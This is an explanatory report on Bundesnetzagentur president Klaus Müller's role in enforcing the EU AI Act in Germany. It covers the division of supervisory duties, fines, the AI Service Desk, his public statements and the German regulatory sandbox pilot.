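# Klaus Müller on enforcing the EU AI Act without holding back innovation

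## What is Klaus Müller's role under the AI Act, and how much discretion does it give him?

Klaus Müller is president of the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's Federal Network Agency, which regulates energy, telecommunications, post and railways. Since 29 July 2026 the agency has also been the country's central supervisor for the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the EU law that sets duties for AI systems according to their risk. Müller has said little in public about AI, mostly in press releases. When the Bundesnetzagentur (2026) announced its new powers, he promised to protect security and basic rights and called the agency an "enabler" for the AI ecosystem.

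Müller is an economist who worked in politics and consumer protection before becoming a regulator. According to the career summary printed with an interview by Rugen, *In Zeiten von Angst, Instabilität und Krieg stoßen Märkte an ihre Grenzen*, he sat in the Bundestag, the federal parliament, from 1998 to 2000 and was environment minister of the state of Schleswig-Holstein from 2000 to 2005, both for the Greens. He then ran the consumer advice centre of North Rhine-Westphalia from 2006 to 2014 and the national consumer federation, vzbv, from 2014 to 2022. He took over the Bundesnetzagentur on 1 March 2022.

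Müller will probably stay in office. On 23 November 2026 the agency's advisory council, a body of federal and state politicians, proposed to keep him until February 2032. The Christian Democrats (CDU) backed him even though the Greens are now in opposition. A dpa report in taz, *Bundesnetzagentur* (2026), described the government's approval as a formality likely to come within weeks, but no news of it had appeared by early December. A second term would cover the whole period in which the AI Act's strictest rules for permitted systems begin to apply.

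### Risk classes and dates

The AI Act bans some practices outright, such as social scoring, where an authority or company rates people by their behaviour and treats them worse in unrelated matters. High-risk systems are legal but must meet strict requirements on matters such as data quality, documentation and human oversight. These include systems for uses listed as sensitive in the Act's Annex III, such as ranking job applicants, and systems that serve as a safety part of a regulated product, such as a lift. Some other systems are subject only to transparency duties. A chatbot, for example, must make clear to users that they are dealing with a machine. Almost no specific duties apply to the remaining systems, such as spam filters. General-purpose models, the large models on which many chatbots run, have their own set of rules.

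The bans have applied since 2 February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Most other provisions, generally including the transparency duties, followed on 2 August 2026. The requirements for Annex III systems were due to start that day too, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027. The date for AI in regulated products is now 2 August 2028. According to the amending regulation, published in the Amtsblatt der Europäischen Union as *Digital-Omnibus-Verordnung zur KI* (2026), the EU changed the timetable and other parts of the Act because technical standards and national authorities were late, which had made compliance more expensive than expected.

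The same regulation also bans AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or depictions of child sexual abuse. The bans apply to a provider if the system is intended to produce such material, or if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has not taken reasonable safeguards. The regulation also loosens the rules by narrowing the term "safety part", which no longer covers AI that only assists users or improves a machine's performance, unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

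The postponement leaves Müller's agency with hardly any high-risk requirements to enforce until December 2027, though it can act against banned practices and a lack of transparency in the meantime.

### How Germany divided the supervision

Member states had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025, and Germany missed the deadline by almost a year. A draft law from December 2024 lapsed when the government changed, and the new government did not present its own until September 2025, according to Monsees and Fuß's *The AI Act in Germany* (June 2026). The Bundestag passed the law on 11 June 2026, along with a resolution welcoming its aim of an innovation-friendly framework with little bureaucracy. The Bundesrat, the chamber of the federal states, followed on 10 July, according to Simmons & Simmons' *The German AI Act Implementing Law* (2026). An attempt to send the law to the mediation committee,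 which settles disputes between the two chambers, failed, as Pappelbaum reported in *KI-Aufsicht in Deutschland* (2026).

The result is the KI-MIG, the law on AI market surveillance and innovation support. The federal law gazette, the Bundesgesetzblatt, published the final text as *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). By default, the law makes the Bundesnetzagentur the market surveillance authority, which checks whether AI systems comply and can order corrections or impose fines. In many cases, though, the law gives this role to another authority. The table lists these exceptions, and its last row shows the division between Germany and the European Commission's AI Office.

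| Authority | AI systems under its supervision | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bundesnetzagentur | All systems that the law does not assign elsewhere | Software that ranks applicants at a private company |
| Independent chamber within the Bundesnetzagentur | High-risk systems in law enforcement, migration and border control, justice and democratic processes | A tool with which the federal police assess evidence |
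| BaFin, the federal financial supervisor | Systems directly connected with the regulated business of the firms it supervises | Credit scoring at a bank |
| Existing product authorities | Systems connected with products under harmonised EU product law | AI in a medical device |
| Authorities of the federal states | Systems of the states' own public bodies; journalistic and advertising uses by media companies | A state police force's analysis software; a newsroom's text generator |
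| AI Office | Systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model; systems that form or belong to very large online platforms and search engines | A chatbot from the company that trained its model |

A single company can fall under more than one authority. BaFin supervises only AI directly linked to regulated financial activity, so on the law's wording it oversees a bank's credit scoring, while the Bundesnetzagentur oversees the bank's recruitment software. The Bundesnetzagentur is also the product authority for radio equipment. The amending regulation has taken machinery out of the ordinary scheme, and the requirements for AI in machines will instead come through the EU's machinery law from August 2028.

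The AI Office has exclusive power over the providers in the table, except for AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure, justice and certain systems of police, border authorities and financial institutions. Müller therefore cannot take action against the maker of a leading chatbot over the chatbot itself. If his agency has well-founded suspicions, it can ask the AI Office to look into the matter, and the Office then has four months to announce that it will use its powers or explain why it won't. Companies that use such a chatbot remain under national supervision, so a private employer in Germany that sorts job applications with one answers to the Bundesnetzagentur.

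The Bundesnetzagentur may take over supervision of AI in the states' public bodies only if the states delegate that power to it. If it suspects a federal tax office of breaking the AI Act in its tax work, it may use its enforcement powers only in agreement with the Federal Ministry of Finance. The agency can set the ministry a deadline, but if the two have not agreed by then, the case passes to the ministry.

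The KI-MIG creates a Coordination and Competence Centre (KoKIVO) at the Bundesnetzagentur. The centre lends expertise to other authorities in complex decisions when they ask for it, and coordinates their cooperation. It also works towards uniform answers to legal questions that concern them all, for which it can set up a committee of federal and state authorities. It helps with voluntary codes of conduct, offers training and recommendations for inspections, and involves civil society, trade unions, business, researchers and the states. The law as published in the Bundesgesetzblatt gives the centre no power to overrule another authority, so Müller can influence how BaFin or a state authority reads the AI Act only by persuading it. Monsees and Fuß saw this weakness in the draft and recommended a clearer mandate for the centre to publish uniform interpretations.

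### Where the law leaves him a choice

Within his remit, Müller has the most freedom before a case begins. The EU's general market surveillance regulation of 2019, on which the AI Act builds, requires authorities to choose their checks by risk, based on factors such as possible hazards, a company's record and complaints. The agency can then decide whether to look first for emotion recognition in workplaces, which the Act largely bans, or for unlabelled deepfakes.

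Scarce staff make such choices unavoidable. The Bundesregierung's March bill, the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), planned 33.2 posts at the Bundesnetzagentur for specialist work and another 9.8 for support functions. It put running material costs at €6.3 million a year, including IT and the regulatory sandbox, a controlled setting in which companies test AI systems before sale. These planning figures predate the law's passage. Even if the agency received every post, about 43 people would have to handle inspections, guidance, complaints and coordination for the whole country.

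The agency has strong powers once it opens a case. It can demand documents, inspect premises during business hours and order a system off the market. The KI-MIG also lets it carry out checks remotely, for example through a programming interface, and bring in outside technicians.

Müller has less discretion once an investigation confirms a breach. Under Article 79 of the AI Act, an authority that finds a risky system in breach of the rules must require the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. If the company fails to act, the authority must itself restrict or prohibit the system. Müller can set a shorter deadline, and his staff can explain to the company how to meet it, but he cannot let a breach stand just because the product is innovative.

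Fines are a different matter. The AI Act, in Article 99 of its 2024 text, sets ceilings for three groups of breaches:

- banned practices: €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover
- most other duties, including those for high-risk systems and transparency: €15 million or 3 per cent
- false, incomplete or misleading information to authorities: €7.5 million or 1 per cent

The maximum fine is the higher of the two figures for large companies and the lower for small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), including start-ups. A start-up with a turnover of €10 million would face at most €700,000 for using a banned practice and at most €300,000 for breaching the high-risk rules.

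Müller cannot change the ceilings or the rule for SMEs, but he can influence whether a company is fined and how large the fine is below the ceiling. The KI-MIG refers fine proceedings to Germany's general law on administrative offences, which leaves prosecution to the authority's discretion and allows it to drop a case if it has proper reasons. The KI-MIG also strengthens the agency's position, because a public prosecutor who later takes over a contested fine can close the case only with the consent of the authority that imposed it. The size of the fine must reflect, among other things, the gravity and duration of the breach, the company's size and its cooperation.

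Müller has had to regulate without such fines before. In the interview with Rugen, after the winter of 2022–23, he complained that the agency's hands were largely tied in the postal market because it had no sanctions for late letters, and he welcomed a planned reform that was to include tougher ones. He will be able to choose whether to fine AI companies, but we can't infer from his remarks about post how he would use that power.

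Two limits reduce the fines the agency can impose. For several duties that Article 99 does not list, the KI-MIG caps fines at €50,000, regardless of the company's size. These include the duty of certain users of high-risk systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights beforehand, and the duty to explain a decision to the person it affects. German authorities and other public bodies cannot be fined, and the agency normally has to give a public body's supervisor a chance to comment before taking measures against that body.

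The law requires less advice than the word "enabler" might suggest. The KI-MIG obliges the Bundesnetzagentur to run training and to provide general information and guidance, especially for SMEs, start-ups and public bodies. The agency does part of this through the AI Service Desk, its information service on the AI Act. The AI Act also requires member states to keep channels open for questions from SMEs. But under the KI-MIG only public bodies, not companies, can ask for advice on whether a particular system they have counts as high-risk, and only after their ministry has agreed to bear the cost. Under the amended AI Act, authorities "can" guide and advise SMEs but do not have to. So Müller must maintain a general service, but how much help an individual start-up gets depends largely on his priorities and budget.

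He cannot choose whether to accept complaints. The Bundesnetzagentur is the central complaints office for the whole AI Act and must run an accessible system for them. If a complaint belongs to BaFin or a state authority, the agency passes it on and tells the complainant where it went. The Act requires the agency to take complaints in its own field into account in its supervision, but does not guarantee that a complaint leads to an investigation or a fine, so the agency can again set priorities. The agency must also act when a company applies to test a high-risk system under real conditions outside a sandbox. It must approve the test if the legal conditions are met, and if it does not reply within 30 days, the test counts as approved.

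Müller also does not always decide alone. He chairs the independent chamber, which handles the most sensitive state uses of AI. Its other two members are the agency's vice-presidents, who can outvote him because the chamber decides by simple majority. The chamber takes instructions from nobody and reports to the Bundestag every year, for the first time by 31 March 2027. For the agency's other AI work, the federal government's bill mentions *Fachaufsicht* by the Federal Ministry for Digital and State Modernisation, a form of supervision under which a ministry can normally direct the substance of an agency's decisions. It is unclear how far a minister could go with such directions, since Article 70 of the AI Act requires national authorities to use their powers independently.

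The KI-MIG requires the government to evaluate the supervisory structure within 18 months, by the end of January 2028. In a second evaluation, due within three years, the government must assess whether enforcement has been innovation-friendly, light on bureaucracy and effective. The first evaluation is due about eight weeks after the high-risk rules for Annex III begin to apply, which is too early to show how Müller's agency handles them.

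## What has Müller said about guidance, bureaucracy and penalties?

Müller has commented publicly on AI supervision mainly in two press statements, from July 2025 and July 2026, and an interview of uncertain date. In them he promised companies guidance and played down their fears of bureaucracy. He does not appear to have commented publicly on fines under the AI Act.

### The AI Service Desk

The Bundesnetzagentur opened the AI Service Desk on 3 July 2025, more than a year before the agency had any powers under the AI Act. In the press release (Bundesnetzagentur, 2025), Müller said the aim was "to put the spotlight on the potential of artificial intelligence". He called the service a "reliable, central point of contact" for anyone who wanted help with the new rules, and said it would support businesses in using AI responsibly.

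In the same press release, Karsten Wildberger, the federal digital minister, used the phrase "business and innovation-friendly" to describe how he imagined national AI supervision. Müller spoke only about help, which was all his agency could offer at the time, and did not describe a style of supervision.

The Service Desk is mainly a website with explanations, examples and answers to common questions. Companies can also send in their own questions. Its central tool is the compliance compass, an online questionnaire that agency staff presented at a network meeting in September 2025. According to their slides, *Die Risikoklassifizierung nach der KI-Verordnung* (Bundesnetzagentur, 2025), it takes less than 15 minutes. The questions follow the AI Act's articles on scope and definitions, banned practices, high-risk systems and transparency. Each question comes with a short explanation and a reference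 to the relevant article.

A start-up that sells private employers software for ranking job applications must first establish whether its product is an AI system. A program that has learned from past applications how to rank candidates would count. A filter that uses a human-written rule to remove everyone without a driving licence probably would not. The start-up is the "provider", the party with most of the duties, because it develops the software and sells it under its own name. The employers who use the software are "deployers" and have fewer duties.

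The compass then covers the banned practices. Ranking CVs is not one of them, but a feature that infers applicants' emotions from a video interview could be, because the Act bans emotion recognition in the workplace.

The most important question for this company is whether its product is high-risk. Employment is one of the eight areas in Annex III, and the listed uses include filtering job applications. Some systems in these areas are exempt, as BVDW, a German association of digital businesses, noted in its comments on the amendment of the Act. For example, a tool that only sorts incoming files by format could be exempt because it performs a narrow procedural task. But under Article 6, the exemption never covers a system that profiles people, meaning it automatically evaluates personal characteristics such as their likely performance at work. Software that scores applicants does this, so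 the start-up's product is almost certainly high-risk. If the start-up adds a chatbot that answers applicants' questions, the transparency duties also apply.

After a quarter of an hour the founders should therefore know their probable risk class and which articles to read, but they won't have a decision they can rely on. According to the Bundesnetzagentur's *AI Act* web page, the agency's online information is non-binding guidance, and only the national courts and the Court of Justice of the EU can give binding interpretations of the Act. Yet the slides recommend the compass as a basis for investment and project decisions. The result also depends on how accurately the founders describe their product. If they wrongly answer that it does not profile anyone, they may conclude that they are exempt, and the agency could later disagree.

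The questionnaire does not show the start-up how to meet the high-risk requirements either, for example how representative its training data must be. Harmonised technical standards are supposed to provide this detail. A company that follows such a standard can presume it meets the requirements the standard covers. The agency's staff called these standards the backbone of the Act's practical implementation and urged companies to help write them, partly to prevent overregulation.

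The compass also leaves out data protection law, because it takes its questions from the AI Act alone. In *Einsatz Künstlicher Intelligenz im Recruitingprozess*, Tacke and Stoll worked through the duties for a similar product, a recruiting and matching app. They devoted half of their article to data protection, including the legal basis for processing applicants' data and the rules on scoring. The 2025 white paper *Simplifying European AI Regulation*, an interview study, found that SMEs often struggle to work out which rules apply to a particular use and how to show compliance with several laws at once. Dr. Datenschutz's *KI-Aufsicht für Unternehmen* argues that data protection authorities usually matter more than the Bundesnetzagentur to companies that use AI.

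The only detailed figures on the Service Desk come from a government answer to a parliamentary question, Deutscher Bundestag's *Zu den Aufsichts- und Kontrollmandaten der Bundesnetzagentur im Bereich der Digitalpolitik* (2026). The service recorded 50,556 page views between its launch and 26 January 2026, or roughly 240 a day. It received about 90 enquiries in the same period, 50 of them from companies and 5 from public authorities.

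Most of those 55 enquiries were fairly basic. Sixteen were about the AI Act in general and eleven were about AI literacy, the duty to ensure that staff know enough about the AI they work with. That duty already applied at the time. Nine enquiries were about the compass, apparently only five were about high-risk AI, and one was about sanctions. There may have been so few enquiries because the website answered most questions, or because few companies had started to prepare. The agency does not seem to have published newer figures, so it is unclear whether demand rose once it gained its powers.

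### The interview on delay and bureaucracy

Müller's fullest remarks on the Act are available only second-hand, in osna.fm's *EU AI Regulation Needs Clarity, German Agency Urges*. The English-language article is undated and does not identify the original interview. It was online by January 2026 and describes the German government as considering a one-year delay to the strictest rules, so the interview probably dates from the second half of 2025. Most of the article is paraphrase, so it is a poor guide to Müller's exact wording.

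In one of the few direct quotations, Müller said that "clarity on the rules applying in Europe is crucial" if Europe wants to be a pioneer in AI. He also saw some use in a delay, because it could allow progress on technical standards and make the rules easier to implement. Osna.fm interpreted him as also implicitly warning against regulatory standstill, but no quotation supports this.

Wanting clarity is compatible with seeing benefits in a delay. Without standards, a company may spend money on the wrong documentation or tests, and more time can prevent this. But while politicians are arguing about the date, the company does not know whether to start now or wait. A delay therefore helps most if the EU agrees on it early and finishes the standards during the extra time.

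Wildberger had gone further in June 2025, saying that Germany was "very open to reviewing the extension of implementation deadlines", according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2025). He too pointed to the late standards. Müller acknowledged the advantages of a delay but, as far as the article shows, did not call for one. The EU eventually postponed the requirements for Annex III systems by 16 months, longer than the one-year delay under discussion at the time of the interview.

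Müller was responding to companies that feared much of their business would count as high-risk. In osna.fm's paraphrase, he said initial assessments showed that high-risk systems were a minority and that worries about excessive bureaucracy were largely unfounded for most applications. He said most systems would face minimal requirements or only transparency duties.

This claim is about the typical AI system and doesn't cover how heavy the burden is for the rest, so it offers little reassurance to the start-up with the CV software. Transparency duties can also cause trouble when guidance comes late. Shortly before the duties took effect in August 2026, Ralf Wintergerst, president of the digital industry association Bitkom, complained that companies had had practically no time to prepare because the central guidelines had only just appeared. His complaint is more about the lack of clarity that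 Müller had warned of than about the amount of paperwork.

Müller was cautious about calls for a European competitor to the large American language models, because nobody had yet shown how to build a profitable business around such a model. He saw better prospects in "industrial applications based on AI models that can generate revenue". Such applications are also closer to his agency's work, since the European AI Office supervises the general-purpose models.

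### Are high-risk systems really a minority?

Müller's claim is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The osna.fm article does not identify the "initial assessments" he relied on. The Bundesnetzagentur likewise says on its website that most AI systems pose no or minimal risk, but gives no figure there.

A white paper by appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in companies, classified a sample of AI systems and put the share of high-risk systems at between 19 and 58 per cent. One further system was possibly banned. The range is so wide because about 39 per cent of the systems could not be clearly classified. The lower figure includes none of them and the upper figure includes them all. High-risk systems would be a majority only if roughly four in five of the unclear cases were high-risk. That supports Müller, though the clearly high-risk systems alone make up almost a fifth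 of the sample.

The white paper is also out of date. It places the list of product safety laws in Annex II, as drafts of the AI Act did, but the final 2024 text has it in Annex I. The 2026 amendment has since narrowed the term "safety part", which should reduce the share of high-risk systems in products. A sample of systems from company departments also can't provide an estimate for all the AI in use in Germany.

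Even if Müller is right about the share of systems, many companies could still face high-risk rules. appliedAI found most of the high-risk systems in human resources, customer service, accounting and finance, and legal departments, which almost every larger company has. A firm with twenty AI tools, one of which screens job applicants, has to deal with the high-risk rules even though 95 per cent of its tools fall outside them.

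The unclear cases arose mainly in critical infrastructure, employment, law enforcement and product safety. According to appliedAI, unclear classifications slow investment and innovation. For companies in these fields, Müller's call for clear rules is more useful than his assurance that most systems face few requirements. A quick questionnaire can help with easy cases, but it can't resolve ambiguities in the law.

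### The "enabler" statement

Müller made his third statement on 29 July 2026, the day the Bundesnetzagentur received its powers. The agency quoted him as saying it would "ensure security and protection of basic rights as well as promoting innovation". He also described it as an "enabler" that everyone working with AI could turn to, and said the goal was a "trusted environment" for developing and using AI.

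A year earlier, in 2025, Müller had talked about AI's potential and its responsible use but had not mentioned basic rights. He was presenting an information service then, whereas in 2026 he was taking over market surveillance, which may explain the difference in emphasis. Two short press quotations are not enough to show that he changed his mind.

Müller's use of the word "enabler" suggests a position similar to that of Wildberger, who told the Bundestag on 20 March 2026 that Germany needed smart regulation that makes innovation possible and does not choke it, according to the Bundesregierung's transcript. But Müller also mentioned basic rights in the statement where he used the word. He did not explain what he would do if innovation and basic rights conflicted, for instance if a promising recruitment tool turned out to disadvantage older applicants.

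The statement may also raise expectations among small companies. In February 2026, *Policy Prompt AI Act* (2026), a briefing from the German AI association KI Bundesverband, had already told start-ups they would finally get a fixed contact at the agency and advice designed for them. The law guarantees them a general service but no individual assessment of their product.

### Penalties and enforcement so far

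Müller's press statements of July 2025 and July 2026 do not mention fines, and neither does osna.fm's account of the interview. The view that he would advise companies before punishing them is therefore an inference from the services he promotes. Those services suggest that he wants companies to seek help early and regards helping them as part of the agency's job. They do not show that he would always issue a warning before a fine, keep fines low or spare a company that had relied on the compass.

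His silence on penalties is weak evidence in any case, because in July 2025 the agency had no power to fine anyone under the AI Act. By July 2026 it did, and the press release mentioned that it would monitor banned practices and transparency duties, but one would not expect an announcement of new responsibilities to include a policy on penalties.

The agency's supervision of online platforms offers a limited comparison. In Germany, its Digital Services Coordinator enforces the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms and other intermediaries. The coordinator received 884 reports through its complaints portal in 2024. As of February 2026, it had not sanctioned any provider based or legally represented in Germany for a possible breach of the act, according to the government's answer in the Deutscher Bundestag document. But the coordinator is independent and takes no instructions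 on its decisions, so its record is weak evidence of how Müller would handle AI cases.

By early December 2026, the Bundesnetzagentur did not appear to have announced any fine, sales ban or recall under the AI Act, or to have published figures on AI complaints. It had held its powers for only four months, and most high-risk requirements did not yet apply. Staffing may also be a reason. Moraht (2026), in *Bundesnetzagentur (BNetzA): Aufsicht ohne Aufseher*, reported that the government planned no additional posts for the agency's work on digital services and platforms despite its new tasks. The lack of public cases is therefore not yet evidence of leniency. A better test would be how the agency treats an employer that uses banned emotion recognition, because it can already act against that.

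## What does Müller expect of regulatory sandboxes, and what did the German pilot show?

Müller commented on regulatory sandboxes in two press releases in spring 2026. The first, the Bundesnetzagentur's *Trilateral pilot project for AI regulatory sandbox simulation successfully concluded* (2026), dated 17 March, announced the end of a pilot project in which his agency and two partners simulated a sandbox with two start-ups. In it, Müller said he wanted "to interlink regulation and innovation constructively" through close cooperation with other authorities, including the data protection authority. He promised a "secure environment" in which companies could develop and test new AI systems, and said this would strengthen Germany's leading role in the responsible use of AI.

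His second comment, on 7 May, was about guidance for AI in medical devices that came out of the pilot. In the Bundesnetzagentur's *Publication of guidance for artificial intelligence in medical devices* (2026), Müller said the guidance gave medical companies "more certainty in the new regulatory environment". He added that the work with the start-ups showed how important dialogue between companies and authorities was for practical regulation.

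He did not promise companies an exemption from the rules or a specific time saving in either statement. His remark about Germany's leading role is doubtful, at least for sandboxes. Ruschemeier (2025) writes in *Experimental regulation for AI governance with regulatory sandboxes* that Spain already had a sandbox by December 2025, when Germany had only simulated one.

### How a sandbox works

The Bundesnetzagentur's *Fostering innovation*, a web page from 2025, traces the idea of regulatory sandboxes to Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which introduced one of the first in November 2015 for financial technology start-ups. Article 57 of the AI Act obliges every member state to have at least one sandbox for AI, alone or together with other states. Only an authority responsible for the Act can set one up.

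A start-up developing a system that warns nurses when a patient's condition worsens would first apply to the authority, which should decide within three months. SMEs, including start-ups, have priority and generally pay nothing, although the authority may pass on exceptional costs.

The start-up and the authority then agree on a sandbox plan, which sets out the aims, scope and duration of the work, who does what, and how to protect the people affected. Under the plan, the company might first test the system on old patient records and only later on one hospital ward.

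The company then develops and tests its product under the authority's supervision. The authority's staff explain which requirements they expect the product to meet, but don't act as the company's lawyers. Tests may take place in a simulated environment or under real conditions. Under Article 59, the company may also reuse personal data lawfully collected for another purpose, but only under narrow conditions and for a project of substantial public interest. If a serious risk can't be contained, the authority can suspend the tests or end the company's participation.

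At the end of the sandbox, the authority writes an exit report on the work, its results and the lessons learned. If the company asks, the authority also gives it written proof of the activities completed. The authority can publish the exit report only if both sides agree.

The company can use these documents in the conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system must pass before sale. Market surveillance authorities and notified bodies, the external organisations that check products, must take the documents positively into account and speed up the procedure "to a reasonable extent". The company must still prove that its product complies. Ruschemeier, summarising the lawyer Deirdre Ahern's analysis, notes that an exit report creates no presumption of conformity. It therefore carries less weight than compliance with a harmonised standard.

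How much time the exit report saves also depends on the product. A notified body often has to examine a medical device, so good documents from the sandbox could shorten that examination. Providers of software that ranks job applicants normally carry out the AI Act's conformity assessment themselves, with no outside examination before sale, though the report could help if the authority inspects the product later.

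### When a participant is safe from fines

The 2024 text of Article 57 rules out fines for breaches of the AI Act if the company keeps to the sandbox plan and the terms of participation and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. It rules out fines under other laws, such as data protection law, only if the authority responsible for that law actively helped supervise the system and gave guidance on how to comply.

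If the start-up followed the authority's guidance but its documentation still has gaps, it pays no fine under the AI Act. It can lose this protection if it connects the system to a second hospital that the plan does not mention. The protection covers only fines, so the authority can still order corrections and the start-up remains liable for damage to others. A patient harmed because the system failed to raise the alarm can seek compensation under the ordinary liability rules, even if the company did everything the authority asked.

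A company that meets the conditions of Article 57 gets the protection directly from the law. *How can AI regulatory sandboxes realise their potential under the AI Act?*, a 2025 policy brief from the appliedAI Institute for Europe, appliedAI's non-profit arm, describes the protection as a "no-enforcement letter", in which the authority commits in advance not to impose certain penalties, but the company does not need such a letter. A written record would still be useful, since the company may later have to show what guidance it received and that it followed it.

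The protection is also of limited value. The AI Act largely exempts research, development and testing before a product goes on sale, so a company has few duties to breach at this stage. The main exception is testing under real conditions, where the protection could matter. It does not cover breaches committed after the company has left the sandbox and started selling the product.

### The German pilot

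The Bundesnetzagentur, the Federal Commissioner for Data Protection and the Hessian digital ministry began their pilot in May 2025. They planned seven months for it, including about five of work with the companies, and announced its conclusion in March 2026. The most detailed account is the final report, ZEVEDI's *AI Regulatory Sandbox Pilot Project*. ZEVEDI, a research network of universities in Hesse that accompanied the project, receives funding from the Hessian digital ministry, so its report is not an independent evaluation.

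The two start-ups, avisé labs and Katulu, each contributed a medical-device project, but the final report does not describe the products. The avisé labs project was probably the system that Marius Khan of the company presented in an interview for the appliedAI Institute's policy brief. It is for patients who move from intensive care to an ordinary ward. An in-ear sensor and a smartwatch measure their vital signs, and a neural network looks for early signs of deterioration, for example from blood poisoning. Katulu's interview in the same brief was about forecasting loads in electricity grids, so it contains little about the medical project.

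The authorities worked through a schedule they had drawn up for each company in place of a formal sandbox plan. They consulted professional associations, researchers and other federal and state authorities, and met regularly to discuss their own experience. The main questions were about where the AI Act overlaps with the EU's Medical Device Regulation and with data protection law. Each company received an exit report with recommendations and a roadmap for its next steps.

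The companies received structured guidance, but nobody tested their products technically. Both products were at an early stage, and neither company had test data that it could safely use under the law. Because Germany had not yet named its authorities under the AI Act, the pilot could not offer the legal protection of a real sandbox, and its exit reports lacked the standing that Article 57 gives to real ones.

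According to ZEVEDI, companies, too, mainly wanted guidance. They often expected more than the authorities could give, because a sandbox does not provide legal advice. ZEVEDI therefore recommends explaining this limit at the start. Confidentiality was another major concern, since useful guidance can require a company to reveal trade secrets.

Khan had hoped for a space where avisé labs could test its system under real conditions while regulators watched. In the interview he said that the company lacked large amounts of real-world data and that simulations could not capture the complexity of a hospital. The pilot did not include such testing, but in the May press release he praised the roadmap for clarifying how the AI Act and the medical rules fit together.

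The published roadmap, in German, lists the AI Act's main requirements for high-risk systems in medical devices. It shows which go beyond the Medical Device Regulation and how the two sets of rules connect. This could save other companies from doing the same comparison before the requirements take effect in August 2028. But the Bundesnetzagentur stressed that the roadmap does not replace an assessment of the individual product. So Müller's "more certainty" means a better overview of the rules, not an assurance that a particular device complies.

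### What the authorities learned

ZEVEDI's clearest recommendation is that a sandbox should accept only projects that raise a legal question that also matters to other companies and seriously hinders innovation. If an ordinary lawyer could answer the question, the company does not need a sandbox. ZEVEDI concludes that a sandbox works as a place for learning and guidance and should not become a general advice service.

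By this standard, a start-up that only wants to know whether its software for ranking applicants is high-risk would probably not get in, because the AI Act already gives a fairly clear answer. It would have to use the AI Service Desk or pay for advice. It would have a better chance with an unsettled question, such as how to test for discrimination when data protection law restricts use of the necessary data. So although Müller calls his agency a contact point for the whole AI ecosystem, its sandbox is likely to serve only a small part of it.

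The report also recommends considering how developed a product is. An applicant should have planning documents, technical documentation and software that the authorities can test, but should still be able to change the design. The authorities should check before admission whether suitable data are available. The two pilot cases would have struggled to meet these conditions because neither had usable test data.

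This is in tension with the same report's argument that companies benefit from early guidance, before mistakes become expensive to fix. To resolve this, ZEVEDI proposes a maturity model that offers different services at different stages. A company with little more than a concept could get a legal feasibility study, while one with a nearly finished product could get a final technical check. This seems sensible, but the pilot tested only the early stage.

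The companies benefited from contact with a network of authorities and from learning which one was responsible for what. Cooperation is essential for medical devices, because a company that follows the Bundesnetzagentur's guidance still has to satisfy the authorities and notified bodies that deal with medical products.

Katulu's Anne Mareike Schlinkert asked in her interview which authority would have the final say if requirements conflicted. The appliedAI Institute proposes a "lead regulator" to coordinate such cases. ZEVEDI's report recommends good contacts and an up-to-date overview of responsibilities but does not name a lead authority. ZEVEDI's *Begleitforschung zum „Pilotprojekt KI-Reallabor“* summarises the September 2025 draft of the KI-MIG, which required the Bundesnetzagentur to work with other authorities whose responsibilities a sandbox project touches. The draft left those authorities'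 supervisory powers intact, so here too Müller would have to rely on persuasion.

The pilot's two cases show that missing data can prevent testing and that a small company may need answers from several authorities at once. Both cases came from the same heavily regulated sector, so they reveal little about software for schools or employers. Neither product went through a conformity assessment during the project, so the cases also cannot show whether a sandbox makes products safer or gets them to market sooner. In March the Bundesnetzagentur said that an exit report "may significantly speed up" this assessment, but the pilot provides no measurement to support that.

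### Has the agency's own sandbox opened?

By early December 2026, the Bundesnetzagentur did not appear to have announced the opening of its sandbox. In its press release of 29 July, it said it was still establishing the sandbox, which would be open to SMEs in particular, but gave no opening date, admission rules or number of places.

The original EU deadline was 2 August 2026, four days after that press release, and the agency still gave this date in March. It is unclear from its announcements whether the EU moved the deadline when it postponed the high-risk requirements, and therefore whether Germany missed it.

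The AI Act sets some conditions for admission, such as priority for SMEs and a three-month limit for decisions. It leaves most of the detail on eligibility, selection and procedure to the European Commission, which published a draft in December 2025. ZEVEDI recommends that the authority publish its selection criteria and use a traffic-light system to sort applications. It expects demand to exceed capacity once sandboxes are established.

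Ruschemeier and ZEVEDI disagree on whether large companies should have access to sandboxes. Ruschemeier wants to exclude the major technology companies and restrict access for other well-resourced firms, so that sandboxes help open up markets that a few global companies dominate. ZEVEDI also puts SMEs first, but argues that authorities may need to see projects from larger and more experienced companies to learn enough. If places are scarce, admitting large companies leaves fewer for the start-ups that the Act is meant to favour.

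Staff will probably be the main constraint. According to Ruschemeier, Ahern predicts that sandboxes will be extremely resource-intensive for regulators because supervision is so complex. In webinar slides from September 2025, the Bundesnetzagentur (2025) itself named expertise and staff as challenges for AI supervision. The appliedAI Institute suggests running the sandbox in batches by sector, for example health projects first and finance projects later, so that the authority does not need experts in every field at once. But a company whose sector comes later may have to wait longer than its product schedule allows.

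Other sandboxes may take some of the demand. The Bundesministerium für Gesundheit (2026), the federal health ministry, announced in May that it was exploring the market for AI *Reallabore* in healthcare. It is unclear whether these would be sandboxes under Article 57. As ZEVEDI points out, the German word also covers projects that promote innovation but have no regulatory function. A company in one of those would not get the AI Act's protection from fines.

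### Should the same staff advise and inspect?

A company in a sandbox shows an authority its unfinished product, including the flaws. If the same authority later inspects the finished product, the company may fear that its openness will count against it and keep problems to itself. The authority may also judge the product too kindly because it helped to shape it. Researchers call it regulatory capture when an authority comes to serve the interests of the companies it oversees.

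Some evidence from abroad suggests that the concern is realistic. In a special issue introduced by Ruschemeier's article, Regine Paul and Heidrun Åm used documents and interviews with officials to examine the AI sandbox of Norway's data protection authority, and they found conflicts between the authority's roles. In the same issue, Lucas Costa dos Anjos and Pablo Leurquin warned about the Brazilian central bank's sandbox for financial products. They argued that if private companies take most of the initiative, supervisors may weaken their own expertise and become easier to capture. Neither sandbox operated under the AI Act, so these studies suggest a risk for Germany but don't show how large it is.

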